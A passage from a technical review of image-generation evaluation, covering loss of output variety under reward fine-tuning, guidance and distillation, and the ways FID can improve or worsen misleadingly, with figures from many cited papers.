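Both versions recover some, but not all, of the variety that RAM loses. At a GenEval score of 0.95, the DreamSim version recovers about 29 per cent of what RAM loses at its best setting. At 0.96, which only one setting of plain RAM reached, it raises variety from 0.174 to 0.225, recovering about 40 per cent of the loss, but is still a quarter less varied than the original model. Passaro and colleagues train this version on one half of DreamSim and evaluate it on the other, which gives it an advantage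 in the test. The MMD version trains on neither half. Its improvement at 0.95, from 0.184 to 0.200, barely exceeds the spread of 0.015 between its seeds, but its improvement at 0.96 is clearer, from 0.174 to 0.196.

A stronger KL penalty would not have had the same effect. With β = 4, plain RAM failed to reach 0.95 on every seed. All three runs peaked between steps 170 and 240 and then got worse.

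Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, reward variety in much the same way. Their method, DRIFT, gives each picture a bonus for its average distance from the others in its group. Passaro and colleagues show that this bonus is equivalent to their own DreamSim reward, up to scale and clipping. DRIFT also adds noise to the prompt's representation during training. Finally, it generates twice as many pictures as it needs and trains on a subset with similar rewards, to stop a few extreme scores from dominating the update.

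Liu and colleagues measure variety directly, in four ways. With PickScore as the reward for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, ordinary GRPO raised the normalised reward from 0.17 to 0.74, while the Vendi Score fell from 72.7 to 36.2 and DreamSim variety fell from 0.65 to 0.38. (The DreamSim figures are on a different scale from Passaro and colleagues' figures for the same model.) DRIFT reached a reward of 0.91 with a Vendi Score of 44.0 and a DreamSim variety of 0.47. Its reward was higher than GRPO's, so less optimisation of the reward can't explain its extra variety. DRIFT's lead over other methods designed to protect variety was smaller. DiverseGRPO, for instance, reached a reward of 0.86 with a Vendi Score of 42.6.

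The paper's largest claimed gain in variety, 81 per cent, needs more caution. It is the average improvement in recall over five other methods, whose recall lay between 0.07 and 0.14. DRIFT's recall was 0.17, against 1 for the original model. A recall of exactly 1 suggests that the original's own pictures serve as the reference. If so, recall falls when a model's pictures move away from the original's, as well as when they lose variety. The results for CADS, which changes only how an existing model generates pictures, fit this reading. CADS scored higher than the original on the other three measures of variety (its Vendi Score was 75.7), but its recall was only 0.70.

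FID gave a similar mixed result on larger sets of prompts. DRIFT's outputs were on average more varied than those of the other reinforcement-learning methods, but their FID against the original model was slightly worse on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and slightly better on 3.5 Medium.

Liu and colleagues also offer a theorem that the bonus leaves the best policy unchanged. This is hard to reconcile with their formula, in which the total bonus over a generation equals the finished picture's distance from the rest of its group, because such a bonus changes which pictures get the highest reward. If the bonus did leave the best policy unchanged, it could help only by changing the path of training.

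Other remedies act only when the model generates images. Liu and colleagues include combined generation from *ImageReFL* (Sorokin et al., 2025) among these, and object that such methods depend on hand-tuned rules and don't address the collapse during training.

### Preference mode collapse

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, study what happens when the reward is a model of human taste. They use "preference mode collapse" for a model's convergence on a narrow range of high-scoring pictures, such as glossy or overexposed ones. To measure it they built DivGenBench, a set of 3,200 prompts in four equal groups, each with its own metric:

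- For portraits of people with specified ages, ethnicities and features, the metric is the average similarity between the generated faces.
- For paintings in named styles, it estimates how much of a collection of real paintings the outputs would match as nearest neighbours, relative to a second set of real paintings.
- For groups of objects, it measures how little the objects' positions overlap between pictures for the same prompt.
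- For prompts that specify light or colour, it adds up the spread of saturation, brightness and contrast.

The image model FLUX.1-dev was trained with HPS-v2.1 as the reward, a preference model that scores how well a picture's vector matches the prompt's. Lower is better for face similarity, and higher is better for the other columns.

| Model | HPS-v2.1 | Face similarity | Style | Layout | Tone |
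|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original FLUX.1-dev | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| Flow-GRPO, with CLIP score added to the reward | 0.343 | 0.276 | 0.133 | 0.506 | 0.316 |
| SRPO | 0.296 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 |
| D²-Align | 0.343 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |

These are direct measurements, but only the layout metric compares pictures for the same prompt. The others compare pictures for prompts that ask for different things, so a model can score badly because it doesn't follow the prompts. This seems to have happened with Flow-GRPO, whose GenEval score fell from 0.663 to 0.517 and CLIP score from 0.315 to 0.283. A separate rating of aesthetic quality fell too, although ImageReward rose slightly. The tuned model had lost variety, but some of its pictures also matched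 their prompts less well.

When 20 evaluators chose the model that best showed the requested variety of light and colour, they picked the original in 26.7 per cent of cases and Flow-GRPO in 7.7 per cent.

Chen and colleagues blame biases in the reward model. They found that adding the word "realistic" to a prompt lowers the HPS-v2.1 score of an overly glossy picture. D²-Align learns a more general correction of this kind, a shift in the prompt's vector, while the image model is frozen. It then trains the image model on the corrected score. The trained model produced more variety than the original on all four metrics, although Jena and colleagues' argument implies that a better reward would only change which picture scores highest.

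The comparison is inconclusive because D²-Align trained the image model for only 20 steps, while the two GRPO methods trained it for 300. The steps of different methods aren't equivalent, but a short run may have stopped before the collapse. SRPO also trained for 20 steps and kept most of its variety, though its HPS-v2.1 score fell below the original's. The table allows one rough comparison at matched reward, between D²-Align and the version of Flow-GRPO with the CLIP score. Both reached 0.343, and D²-Align was better on all four metrics of variety. Chen and colleagues also report that adding the learned shift to DanceGRPO, without changing its other settings, reduced the collapse. This is better evidence that the direction of the reward matters, and it is compatible with Jena and colleagues' argument if training stops well before the optimum.

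### FID as the reward

*Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses FID itself as the training reward. Its main model, SiT, generates pictures from the categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, rather than from text prompts. FID gives one number for thousands of pictures, so it doesn't show how much each one contributed. Li and colleagues therefore generate a pool of 5,000 pictures, replace 50 of them with new ones from the same categories and recompute the FID. All 50 new pictures receive the same reward, which is higher when the pool's FID is lower.

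For comparison, they first trained SiT on ImageReward, and FID rose from 8.30 to 34.26. They call this a collapse in diversity, but their only evidence is the worse FID and some sample pictures, which look alike and contain strange rainbow patterns. The patterns alone would raise FID, though a loss of variety is still plausible given the other studies.

Training on FID instead lowered FID to 5.77 after 450 steps, the best checkpoint in the training log, but it rose to 6.04 by step 500. The untuned model's FID is 8.86 in the log and 8.30 in the main results, so the improvement is between 2.5 and 3.1.

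Li and colleagues checked the result with other metrics. The Fréchet distance on features from DINOv2, an encoder trained without labels, fell from 230 to 165, and KID fell by more than half. Precision rose from 0.698 to 0.729. The evidence on variety was mixed. Recall fell from 0.753 to 0.726, while Coverage, the share of real images that have a generated image close by, rose from 0.870 to 0.895. Recall is calculated using spheres around the generated images, so it can fall when outlying images disappear, even if those images were defective. The paper concludes that diversity was "well preserved", which is a fair reading of two small changes in opposite directions. It doesn't report pairwise distances within a category, which could help decide between them.

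### Which distillation losses reduce coverage?

Distillation raises the same problem without a reward. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models*, carried pass@k over from programming problems to pictures. They treat each prompt as a problem and an automatic test such as GenEval as the checker. If $c$ of the $n$ pictures for a prompt pass, their estimate for that prompt is

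$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

the chance that a random choice of $k$ of those pictures includes at least one that passes. They average this over all prompts. Where a test gives a graded score, they use the expected best score among $k$ pictures.

Suppose a student model always succeeds on one prompt and never on another, while its teacher succeeds on each 40 per cent of the time. The student has the higher pass@1, 0.5 against 0.4. With four pictures per prompt, the student still scores 0.5, but the teacher scores $1 - 0.6^4$, or 0.87. A crossover like this means the student rarely or never succeeds on some prompts that the teacher can manage. Wang and colleagues also measured the average distance between the pictures' CLIP vectors, because a crossover doesn't show whether the student's pictures for a given prompt look alike.

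Wang and colleagues compared five published few-step models (the students) with their slower teachers on four tests, using 256 pictures per prompt. The student led at $k = 1$ in all 20 comparisons, but the teacher overtook it at larger $k$ in 16 of them. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and its fast version, Turbo, they examined three prompts that both models always got right, and the teacher's pictures were 2.5 to 3.4 times as far apart as Turbo's. Errors by the checkers are unlikely to explain the crossovers, because when the team paired pictures with the wrong prompts, one checker passed 1 of 3,200 pairs and another passed none of 2,108.

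The five pairs differ in architecture, training data and distillation method. Wang and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment that kept the teacher (FLUX.1-dev), the four-step student architecture and the dataset fixed, and varied the loss. DMD2 combines the distribution matching described above with an adversarial term, in which a second network is trained to tell generated pictures from real ones and the student is trained to make its pictures harder to tell apart from real ones. ADD uses an adversarial loss without distribution matching. MeanFlow uses neither, and trains the student to predict the teacher's average direction of movement over a longer stretch of the path from noise to picture.

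| Loss | Best of 64 pictures, during training | Average CLIP distance | Final student against the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMD2 | rises, then declines | falls sharply | ahead at small $k$, then behind |
| ADD | peaks early, stays below the teacher | steady, well below the teacher | ahead up to $k = 16$, behind at 32 and 64 |
| MeanFlow | rises throughout, ends above the teacher | nearly constant | ahead at every $k$ |

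MeanFlow's result shows that a model can generate in four steps without losing coverage. Wang and colleagues attribute reduced coverage to distribution-matching and adversarial losses as a group, but both of the losses that reduced it contain an adversarial term, and no run used distribution matching alone. The reverse KL may well contribute, as the argument about missing modes suggests, but this comparison doesn't isolate its effect.

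Another possible cause is guidance, a setting that strengthens the prompt's influence during generation by exaggerating the difference between the model's predictions with and without the prompt. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, with no further training, a guidance scale of 7 gave the best average score for a single picture. As the number of pictures grew, a scale of 3.5 soon overtook it, and eventually a scale of 1 did too. A distilled student that runs at high guidance could therefore lose coverage regardless of the loss function used to train it.

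To separate the two, Wang and colleagues evaluated the DMD2 student at guidance scales of 1, 3.5 and 7. The best-of-64 score rose and then declined at all three scales, and at a scale of 1 the CLIP distance fell along with it. Higher guidance made the decline worse. At the end of training, the student at a scale of 7 was behind the teacher from $k = 8$ onward, and by more than 11 points at $k = 64$. At a scale of 1 it was still ahead, though its lead narrowed as $k$ grew. At a scale of 3.5, MeanFlow kept its variety while DMD2 lost much of it, so guidance can't account for the whole difference.

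## When does FID get worse although nothing has collapsed?

Population-level and per-sample scores can disagree without any post-training. A diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion 1.5 turns noise into a picture through a series of denoising steps, and the user chooses how many. Extra steps follow the model's path from noise to picture more accurately but leave its weights unchanged. In *Tortoise and Hare Guidance* (Lee, Pak and colleagues, 2025), going from 20 steps to 50 with this model on COCO captions raised average ImageReward from 0.101 to 0.148 but worsened FID against COCO's photographs from 13.4 to 14.1. Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, call this a sign reversal.

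The effect is small, and it depends on the choice of per-instance metric. FID hardly changed between 20 and 35 steps, so its rise came between 35 and 50. The average CLIP score fell slightly, from 26.37 to 26.30, so of the two automatic scores only ImageReward improved. Lee and Kim also cite two other groups. One found that FID can rise with more steps, and the other found that it levels off.

A more accurate calculation could worsen the match with real data because the path that the steps approximate is the one the model has learned, including its errors. *Stable Continuous-Time Consistency Distillation* (2026) offers this as a possible explanation for why the FID of a generator of small images rose from 2.08 with 35 network evaluations to 2.22 with 199.

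### The choice of reference data

Lee and Pak (2026), in *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, examined whether the reference data affect which way FID moves. They ran Stable Diffusion 1.5 at eight step counts, from 15 to 50, on the captions of six datasets, generating one picture per reference image and keeping each prompt's random seed fixed. ImageReward generally rose with the number of steps. FID also rose on COCO, Flickr30K and ImageNet, but it fell on two face datasets, CelebA-HQ and FFHQ, and stayed nearly flat on MJHQ-30K, a set of Midjourney-generated images.

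Lee and Pak describe each dataset by two numbers. Density is the average of $-\log d$, where $d$ is the distance in Inception features from an image to its 80th-nearest neighbour in the same dataset. Effective rank estimates how many directions the features spread over. They then fit a two-level model. Within dataset $j$, FID is a straight line in the number of steps, and the slope of that line depends on the density $Z_j$:

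$$\text{FID}_{ij} = \beta_{0j} + \beta_{1j}N_{ij} + \epsilon_{ij}, \qquad \beta_{1j} = \gamma_{10} + \gamma_{11}Z_j + u_{1j}.$$

The estimate of $\gamma_{11}$, which relates density to the slope, was negative, so extra steps tend to help FID more, or harm it less, when the reference data are dense. Adding density to the model reduced the variance of the unexplained part of the slope, $u_{1j}$, by 70.7 per cent. Effective rank reduced it by 66.1 per cent. With ImageReward instead of the number of steps, the reductions were 54.8 and 53.0 per cent.

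The table gives density as the typical distance to the 80th neighbour, so a smaller number means denser data. The last two columns give the share of the variation in FID that a linear fit on precision or on recall explains.

| Reference data | Typical distance | FID with more steps | R² with precision | R² with recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-HQ | 10.6 | falls | 0.951 | 0.001 |
| FFHQ | 11.9 | falls | 0.989 | 0.672 |
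| COCO | 14.4 | rises | 0.676 | 0.833 |
| ImageNet | 14.6 | rises | 0.690 | 0.949 |
| MJHQ-30K | 15.5 | nearly flat | 0.734 | 0.025 |
| Flickr30K | 16.4 | rises | 0.314 | 0.850 |

The 70.7 per cent figure seems to rest mostly on the contrast between the two face datasets and the other four. Among those four, density predicts poorly whether FID rises. MJHQ-30K is sparser than COCO and ImageNet, but FID rises on those two and not on MJHQ-30K. Six datasets are also very few for this kind of model, and they differ in more than density. Lee and Pak acknowledge that Stable Diffusion 1.5 may handle some subjects better than others. Their simplified theory does not produce a reversal either. It adds noise of variance $\lambda^2$ to reference features that fill $r$ of $D$ dimensions, and the resulting distance is about $(D-r)\lambda^2$, so less noise always gives a better score.

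FID tracked precision more closely on the faces, and recall more closely on COCO, Flickr30K and ImageNet. Lee and Pak conclude that on widely spread data FID mainly reflects coverage, so it can worsen when recall falls even if precision improves. But each R² comes from only eight points, and all the metrics may simply be changing together as the steps increase. Lost variety usually lowers recall too, so these results alone don't rule it out.

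Changing the metric did not remove the dependence on the reference data. Density explained 76 per cent of the variance in slopes for KID and 83 per cent for the Fréchet distance on DINOv2 features. These tests show that the slopes still differ between datasets, but they do not show that each slope keeps its sign. *Tortoise and Hare Guidance* provides more direct evidence for COCO, where CMMD, a kernel distance on CLIP features, rose from 0.562 at 20 steps to 0.589 at 50.

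### A shift towards simpler pictures

To find out what changes in the pictures, Lee and Kim split the Fréchet distance into contributions from separate directions in feature space, a method they also apply to FVD. They start from the two Gaussians that FID compares. There are many ways to move the points of the reference Gaussian so that they form the generated one, and FID equals the average squared movement under the most economical of them. If this map sends a reference point $x$ to $T(x)$, the contribution of a direction $w$ is the average squared movement along it:

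$$\text{FD}(w) = \mathbb{E}\big[(w^{\top}(x - T(x)))^2\big].$$

The contributions from a full set of perpendicular directions add up to FID. Each has a mean part, the squared gap between the two means along $w$, and a covariance part, which comes from differences in spread and correlation. Suppose the reference has two independent features, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the generated set matches except for a mean of 0.5 on the first feature and a standard deviation of 0.5 on the second, FID is 0.5. Each feature contributes 0.25, the first through its mean and the second through its spread.

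Lee and Kim then look for the directions that contribute most to FID. For Stable Diffusion 1.5 at 50 steps against COCO, one of the 2,048 directions accounted for 24.0 per cent of FID, and the next two accounted for 3.8 and 2.5 per cent.

A direction in Inception features has no obvious meaning, so the researchers built a dictionary of 24 photographic concepts, each with two opposite poles, such as a single clean subject and a cluttered scene. They used CLIP to find the 10% of COCO images closest to each pole, and took the difference between the two groups' average Inception features as the concept's direction. They then used sparse regression to express the top direction as a combination of concepts. Composition simplicity had the largest weight, 0.55, followed by depth of field at 0.12.

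The last step is to hold the directions fixed and repeat the measurement at all eight step counts. The top direction accounted for 66 per cent of the change in FID, and the next two for 3 and 2 per cent. Most of the top direction's contribution came from the difference in means (85 per cent at 50 steps). Along this direction, the average generated picture was 0.58 standard deviations from the average COCO photograph at 15 steps and 0.69 at 50. COCO has many scenes cluttered with objects, and extra steps moved the model's pictures further from them.

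The name only partly fits the direction. The combination of concepts has a cosine of 0.74 with it, and the direction for composition simplicity alone accounts for about two fifths of the rise in FID, not two thirds. Lee and Kim repeated the comparison at 50 steps with DINOv2 features. Composition simplicity again described the top direction best, but the fit was weaker, with a cosine of 0.41, and that direction accounted for 14 per cent of the distance.

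The spread of the outputs changed much less. Across the many directions that each contribute little, the generated variance shrank by about 1.5 per cent between 15 and 50 steps, which offset part of the rise in FID. At 50 steps the model did have less variety than COCO in some respects, with only 56 per cent of COCO's variance along the second direction, which relates to brightness, weather and whether a scene is indoors. But that direction contributed just 3 per cent of the change in FID, so most of this gap already existed at fewer steps.

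Lee and Kim also ran the analysis on all six datasets that Lee and Pak used. Extra steps moved the average picture in a similar direction each time, with cosines between 0.52 and 0.88. The shift led away from COCO, Flickr30K and ImageNet and towards the two collections of faces. It also led away from MJHQ-30K, but the decrease in other directions cancelled this out. This suggests that FID depends on where the reference data lie relative to the shift, and that density may matter less than Lee and Pak's model implies.

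Neither paper compares several pictures for the same prompt at different step counts, so the case against collapse is indirect. It rests on the weights being the same and the overall spread barely changing.

### Stronger guidance looks the same but reduces variety

Increasing guidance also raises both ImageReward and FID. In *Tortoise and Hare Guidance*, going from a scale of 2.5 to 8.5 raised ImageReward from −0.29 to 0.17 and FID from 8.4 to 14.9. The pictures at 2.5 had the best FID, but some had poor detail or did not match their prompts well. Near the usual setting of 50 steps and a scale of 7.5, the two kinds of change are almost indistinguishable:

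| Change | FID | CMMD | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 35 to 50 steps | +0.79 | +0.017 | +0.021 |
| From guidance 7.5 to 8.5 | +0.77 | +0.014 | +0.027 |

The case for expecting a loss of variety is much stronger for guidance than for extra steps. *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026) explains that guidance approximately multiplies the probability of each picture $x$ by $p(c \mid x)^{\beta}$, where $c$ is the prompt and $\beta$ is the strength of guidance. If a photograph fits the words "a lighthouse" twice as well as a watercolour by this measure, a strength of 1 favours the photograph by two to one, and a strength of 7.5 favours it by about 180 to one. The resulting distribution has the same form as the optimum of reward fine-tuning under a KL penalty, with $\log p(c \mid x)$ as the reward.

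Ho and Salimans introduced the method in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) and found that stronger guidance improved individual samples but made the set less varied. They got their best FID with very weak guidance. *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) switched guidance off for part of the denoising process. With Stable Diffusion 1.4, this raised the Vendi Score from 4.27 to 4.86 and recall from 0.50 to 0.60, and lowered FID from 16.7 to 15.7. With Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the Vendi Score rose from 1.81 to 2.02 while ImageReward fell from 0.54 to 0.48.

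*Breaking the Lock-in* (2026) reports an exception to the loss of variety under guidance. Increasing guidance from 3 to 10 on Stable Diffusion 3 raised the Vendi Score from 2.54 to 4.19. Recall was very low throughout, falling from 0.052 to 0.015 at a scale of 7 and then rising to 0.035. Precision fell too little for distortion to be a convincing explanation, although very strong guidance can distort pictures, and distorted pictures may differ more from one another. The loss of variety is well supported, but it does not appear in every model or on every measure.

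It is also unclear how much of the rise in FID under guidance comes from lost variety. Guidance tends to make pictures overexposed and oversaturated, which also shifts the mean. Lee and Kim decomposed only the effect of extra steps.

### One-step FLUX ranks above 25-step FLUX

Human judgement can disagree with FID even when a per-instance metric agrees with FID. *Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation* (Lin, Xia and colleagues, 2025) compared several fast image models with their slower originals. One comparison was between FLUX-Schnell, a distilled model run with a single step, and FLUX-Dev, run with 25 steps.

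| 10,000 COCO captions | FID | Patch FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX-Schnell, 1 step | 18.8 | 23.7 | 33.7 |
| FLUX-Dev, 25 steps | 26.3 | 32.8 | 32.9 |

Patch FID uses full-resolution crops to capture fine detail. The one-step model scored better on all three metrics, but human raters preferred the 25-step pictures. The percentage of comparisons the one-step model won, minus the percentage it lost, was −36.6 on visual fidelity, −24.4 on structural integrity and −2.8 on match with the prompt. Lin and colleagues also saw the drop in quality themselves. The raters judged pictures for a different set of prompts from the one used for the metrics, but that seems unlikely to explain such a clear contradiction.

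The metrics also ranked SDXL, an earlier model, above FLUX-Dev when both used 25 steps. Raters did not compare the two directly, but they preferred FLUX-Dev to Lin and colleagues' own 25-step model by a wide margin. They also preferred that model to SDXL, though only barely on two of the three criteria.

Automatic metrics did detect a severe failure. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo at one step had an FID of 55.7, against 19.2 for its original at 25 steps, and raters strongly preferred the original. The metrics were less reliable for comparing models that all produced reasonably good pictures. Because the CLIP score agreed with FID, the FLUX result isn't a sign reversal in Lee and Kim's sense. FLUX-Dev's polished pictures may simply differ more in style from COCO's everyday photographs, but Lin and colleagues did not test this or measure variety.

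### Could fine-tuning have the same effect?

If a reward model gives higher scores to pictures with a single subject in the centre, training on it would move the average output further from COCO's cluttered scenes. FID could then rise even if the pictures for each prompt remained as varied as before. This extrapolates from the work on step counts, which used one image model and one sampling method. Yunghee Lee is the first author of all three main papers on that subject. Neither Lee and Pak nor Lee and Kim analysed an image model before and after post-training.

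Passaro and colleagues measured drift without lost variety in their legible-text model after fine-tuning it with the DreamSim bonus. However, the reward explicitly encouraged variety, and they measured drift against the original model's output, not COCO. The case shows that such drift is possible, but not that it is common or related to composition.

The direction in which a fine-tuned model drifts will depend on its reward. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025), a study of filling in missing parts of images, found that PickScore favours simple compositions, dim light and muted colours, while HPSv2 favours complex compositions, bright light and vivid colours. If these preferences carry over to whole images, training on PickScore could make a model's images simpler and so less like COCO's in that respect, while training on HPSv2 could bring them closer. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image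 Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found that different rewards introduce different biases.

Some shifts of this kind also reduce variety. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) examined 205 failures of a reward-trained model and found that it repeatedly produced photorealistic pictures when prompts explicitly asked for another style, such as a storybook illustration. This could even improve FID if the reference set consists of photographs.

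For the same reason, a rise in FID that comes mainly from the mean doesn't rule out collapse. In the lighthouse example with $\beta = 0.05$, the mean term accounts for 82 per cent of the Fréchet distance (0.58 out of 0.70), close to the 85 per cent that Lee and Kim found for their top direction, yet about three quarters of the watercolours have disappeared. A directional decomposition can identify the attribute that changed. To tell whether every picture changed a little or one kind of picture replaced another, evaluators also need to measure variety within each prompt, or test whether the outputs as a whole have become narrower.

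## What can be wrong when the population-level score improves?

FID can also drop without the generator getting better. The generator may match the feature statistics that FID compares while still producing visibly artificial images. It may also copy its training images, in which case its per-sample scores look good too.

### Training directly on the Fréchet distance

Every term in the Fréchet distance is differentiable, so in principle a generator can train on it as a loss. But a reliable covariance for 2,048 features takes tens of thousands of images, and backpropagating through that many at every step is impractical for most developers. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) solves this with a method called FD-loss. At each step the generator makes 1,024 images, whose features update a running estimate of the mean and covariance. The loss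 uses the whole estimate, but gradients flow only through the newest images. This method also gives each image its own gradient, unlike the method of Li and colleagues, which used FID as a reinforcement-learning reward.

Training with statistics from the current batch alone worsened the FID of pMF-B, a small one-step generator of ImageNet pictures, from 3.31 to 3.84. With the running estimate, FID fell to 0.81, and three larger models reached 0.72. ImageNet's held-out validation images, which are real photographs, score worse, with an FID of 1.68 against the training images.

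Yang and colleagues therefore asked 17 participants to compare pairs of three-by-three image grids and choose the one with the higher visual fidelity, collecting 2,929 votes. Participants preferred the tuned models to the base models in all three families of generator. But they also preferred real photographs to the best tuned model, even though that model had a better FID (0.77) than the photographs.

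The tuned models in the study were trained on three encoders at once, so the votes don't show what people think of the models with an FID of 0.72, which were trained on Inception alone. The participants also didn't judge variety across the whole set of outputs, but the available figures on it are good. In the best tuned model, recall rose from 0.59 to 0.68 and precision fell from 0.80 to 0.77, which brought both closer to the values for real photographs (0.66 and 0.75).

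To test whether FID ranks generators correctly, Yang and colleagues trained pMF-B on different encoders. Besides DINOv2, they used MAE, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images, and SigLIP, which learns to match images with text. They divided each model's Fréchet distance by the distance for real validation images, so a score of 1 means the generated images are as close to the training images as the validation images are.

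| Encoder used for training | FID | Ratio on CLIP | Average ratio on six encoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 3.31 | 23.30 | 13.70 |
| Inception | 0.81 | 21.07 | 10.81 |
| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 15.83 | 8.47 |
| MAE | 6.42 | 13.19 | 6.63 |
| SigLIP | 7.71 | 10.84 | 5.85 |
| SigLIP, Inception and MAE | 0.94 | 9.81 | 4.20 |
| Real validation images | 1.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The six-encoder average includes the encoders that the models trained on, so the CLIP column is the fairer comparison. Among the models that trained on one encoder, the order on CLIP is the reverse of the order on FID. SigLIP's similarity to CLIP may explain part of its lead, but the model trained on MAE, which learns without text, also did much better than the one trained on Inception. Yang and colleagues say the models with worse FIDs drew objects with better structure, but they base this on sample pictures because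 the participants didn't compare these models with one another.

Training on Inception alone still improved the base model on every measure in the table. The pictures became clearly worse only under more extreme settings. In a stress test, Yang and colleagues raised the learning rate a hundredfold and also optimised the Inception Score, which rewards pictures that the Inception network classifies confidently and into many different categories. The resulting model had an Inception Score of 660, compared with 232 for real photographs, and its FID improved from the base model's 3.31 to 2.09. But its pictures had unnatural colours and obvious artefacts, and its six-encoder average rose to 50.66.

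### Fréchet hacking

Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AdvFD*, use the term "Fréchet hacking" for training that keeps improving the chosen distance while the pictures, or their distances measured with other encoders, get worse. In their clearest demonstration, they froze the generator, pMF-B, and learned a single noise pattern to add to every picture, only to lower FID. FID fell from 3.31 to 2.56, although the noise was plainly visible. The underlying pictures were unchanged, so the improvement can't have come from better content or greater variety.

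The same thing can happen gradually during training. Gao and colleagues trained JiT-B, another ImageNet generator, on the Fréchet distance with Inception features (FID). Between 50,000 and 75,000 steps, FID fell by 29.4 per cent, while the Fréchet distance with CLIP features, which were not used in training, rose by 8.5 per cent. This is only one part of one run, and the rise on CLIP is modest, but an evaluator who looked only at FID would have kept the later checkpoint.

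Training for too long can also cause damage that shows up in FID. When Gao and colleagues gave JiT-B extra steps on the three-encoder version of FD-loss, FID rose from 1.00 to 1.71. Their averages imply that the mean ratio on the three encoders used in training rose from about 2.6 to 6.8, while the mean on three other encoders hardly changed (8.45 to 8.63). This is not hacking by their definition, because the distances being optimised got worse.

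Their remedy, AdvFD, adds an encoder that keeps learning. In alternating steps, the generator reduces the Fréchet distance and the encoder changes its features to increase it again, which exposes differences that the fixed encoders miss. The encoder could also increase the distance without exposing any new differences, by making all its features larger, because multiplying them by $c$ multiplies the distance by $c^2$. Gao and colleagues prevent this by rescaling the features so that those of real images always have roughly unit variance in every direction. Without the rescaling, FID rose to 10.69.

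With it, AdvFD lowered JiT-B's FID from 1.00 to 0.79 and its average ratio on the three untrained encoders from 8.45 to 6.03. The improvement was much smaller on the larger pMF models, for example from 2.69 to 2.50 on pMF-H. All these figures are Fréchet distances, so they aren't enough to show that people would prefer the pictures.

### Noise that scores better than photographs

Without using a generator, Chen adjusted the pixels of 512 pure-noise images until the mean and covariance of their Inception features approached those of a set of ImageNet photographs. The images still looked like noise, yet their FID was 24.7. A separate set of real photographs had a worse FID of 58.6 against the same reference.

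This is possible because FID depends only on means and covariances, so two sets that agree on those have an FID of zero however else they differ. In the lighthouse example, where photographs sit at +1 on the only feature and watercolours at −1, the reference has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A generator whose outputs follow a Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation would have an FID of zero, even though most of its pictures would be neither photographs nor watercolours. Chen proves that for every reference distribution with finite, nonzero variance, there is a different distribution with an FID of zero. The Gaussian with the same mean and covariance is an example unless the reference is itself Gaussian, in which case one can replace the Gaussian in each principal direction with a coin toss between two values.

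However, the gap between 24.7 and 58.6 exaggerates the problem. Much of the 58.6 is sampling error, because there are only 512 images for 2,048 features. Chen fitted the noise images to the same photographs he used to score them, so they could match even chance patterns in the reference sample. Neither fresh photographs nor a generator that never had access to the reference could do that.

A larger sample removes this advantage but not the underlying weakness. Chen also built an artificial two-peaked distribution with the same mean and covariance as the features of real pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled images. With 2,000 samples on each side, FID was 24.5 for the artificial features and 24.3 for real ones. With 25,000, it was 2.00 and 1.99. KID also compares skewness, but it did no better on the noise images, giving estimates of practically zero for both the noise and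 the real photographs.

### Can a better encoder or distance prevent this?

In *Representation Distribution Matching for One-Step Visual Generation*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced both the distance and the encoder. They trained on a kernel distance that, unlike FID, is zero only if the two feature distributions are identical. They chose DINOv2 as the encoder, and in its features their starting model's images were still far from real ones. They measured progress with a third distance, again scaled so that real validation images score 1.

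Training on DINOv2 alone lowered this score from 1.81 to 1.01, practically the level of real photographs. Some pictures improved, including a lizard that became hard to tell from a photograph, but others kept obvious mistakes, such as a typewriter with an implausible arrangement of keys. Matched means and covariances can't explain this failure, because the training distance compares more than those. More likely, DINOv2's features carry too little information about the layout of keys for the mistake to affect the score.

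Feng and colleagues conclude that a generator can push the score on any single encoder below that of real images while its pictures stay visibly fake. Their test supports a slightly weaker claim, since the score on DINOv2 reached that of real images but did not fall below it. The scores below that level, 0.67 on Inception and 0.60 on MAE, come from the FD-loss model in Yang and colleagues' human study.

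Their remedy, iRDM, trains on ten encoders and gives the most weight to those on which generated images are furthest from real ones. Starting from that FD-loss model, it lowered the average score on 14 encoders from 2.05 to 1.30. The average fell from 1.98 to 1.54 on the four encoders that it did not train on, about half the drop on the other ten, where it fell from about 2.08 to 1.20 (calculated from the other averages).

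Feng and colleagues used PickScore as an independent check, and iRDM's pictures scored higher than the starting model's in 71.2 per cent of matched pairs. They also scored higher than real photographs in 63.6 per cent of categories. That may mean the pictures are more attractive than ordinary photographs, but it's a reason not to treat PickScore as a measure of realism.

Matching a distribution can also raise per-instance scores because of what the reference set contains. Feng and colleagues used iRDM to turn a four-step text-to-image model, FLUX.2 [klein], into a one-step model. The new model scored higher than the original on GenEval (0.826 against 0.794) and PickScore (22.76 against 22.58). The reference set consisted of the original model's own pictures, selected using PickScore and GenEval's checks. A model that matches the original's best pictures can be expected to score higher than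 the original does on average.

### A model that copies can pass both kinds of test

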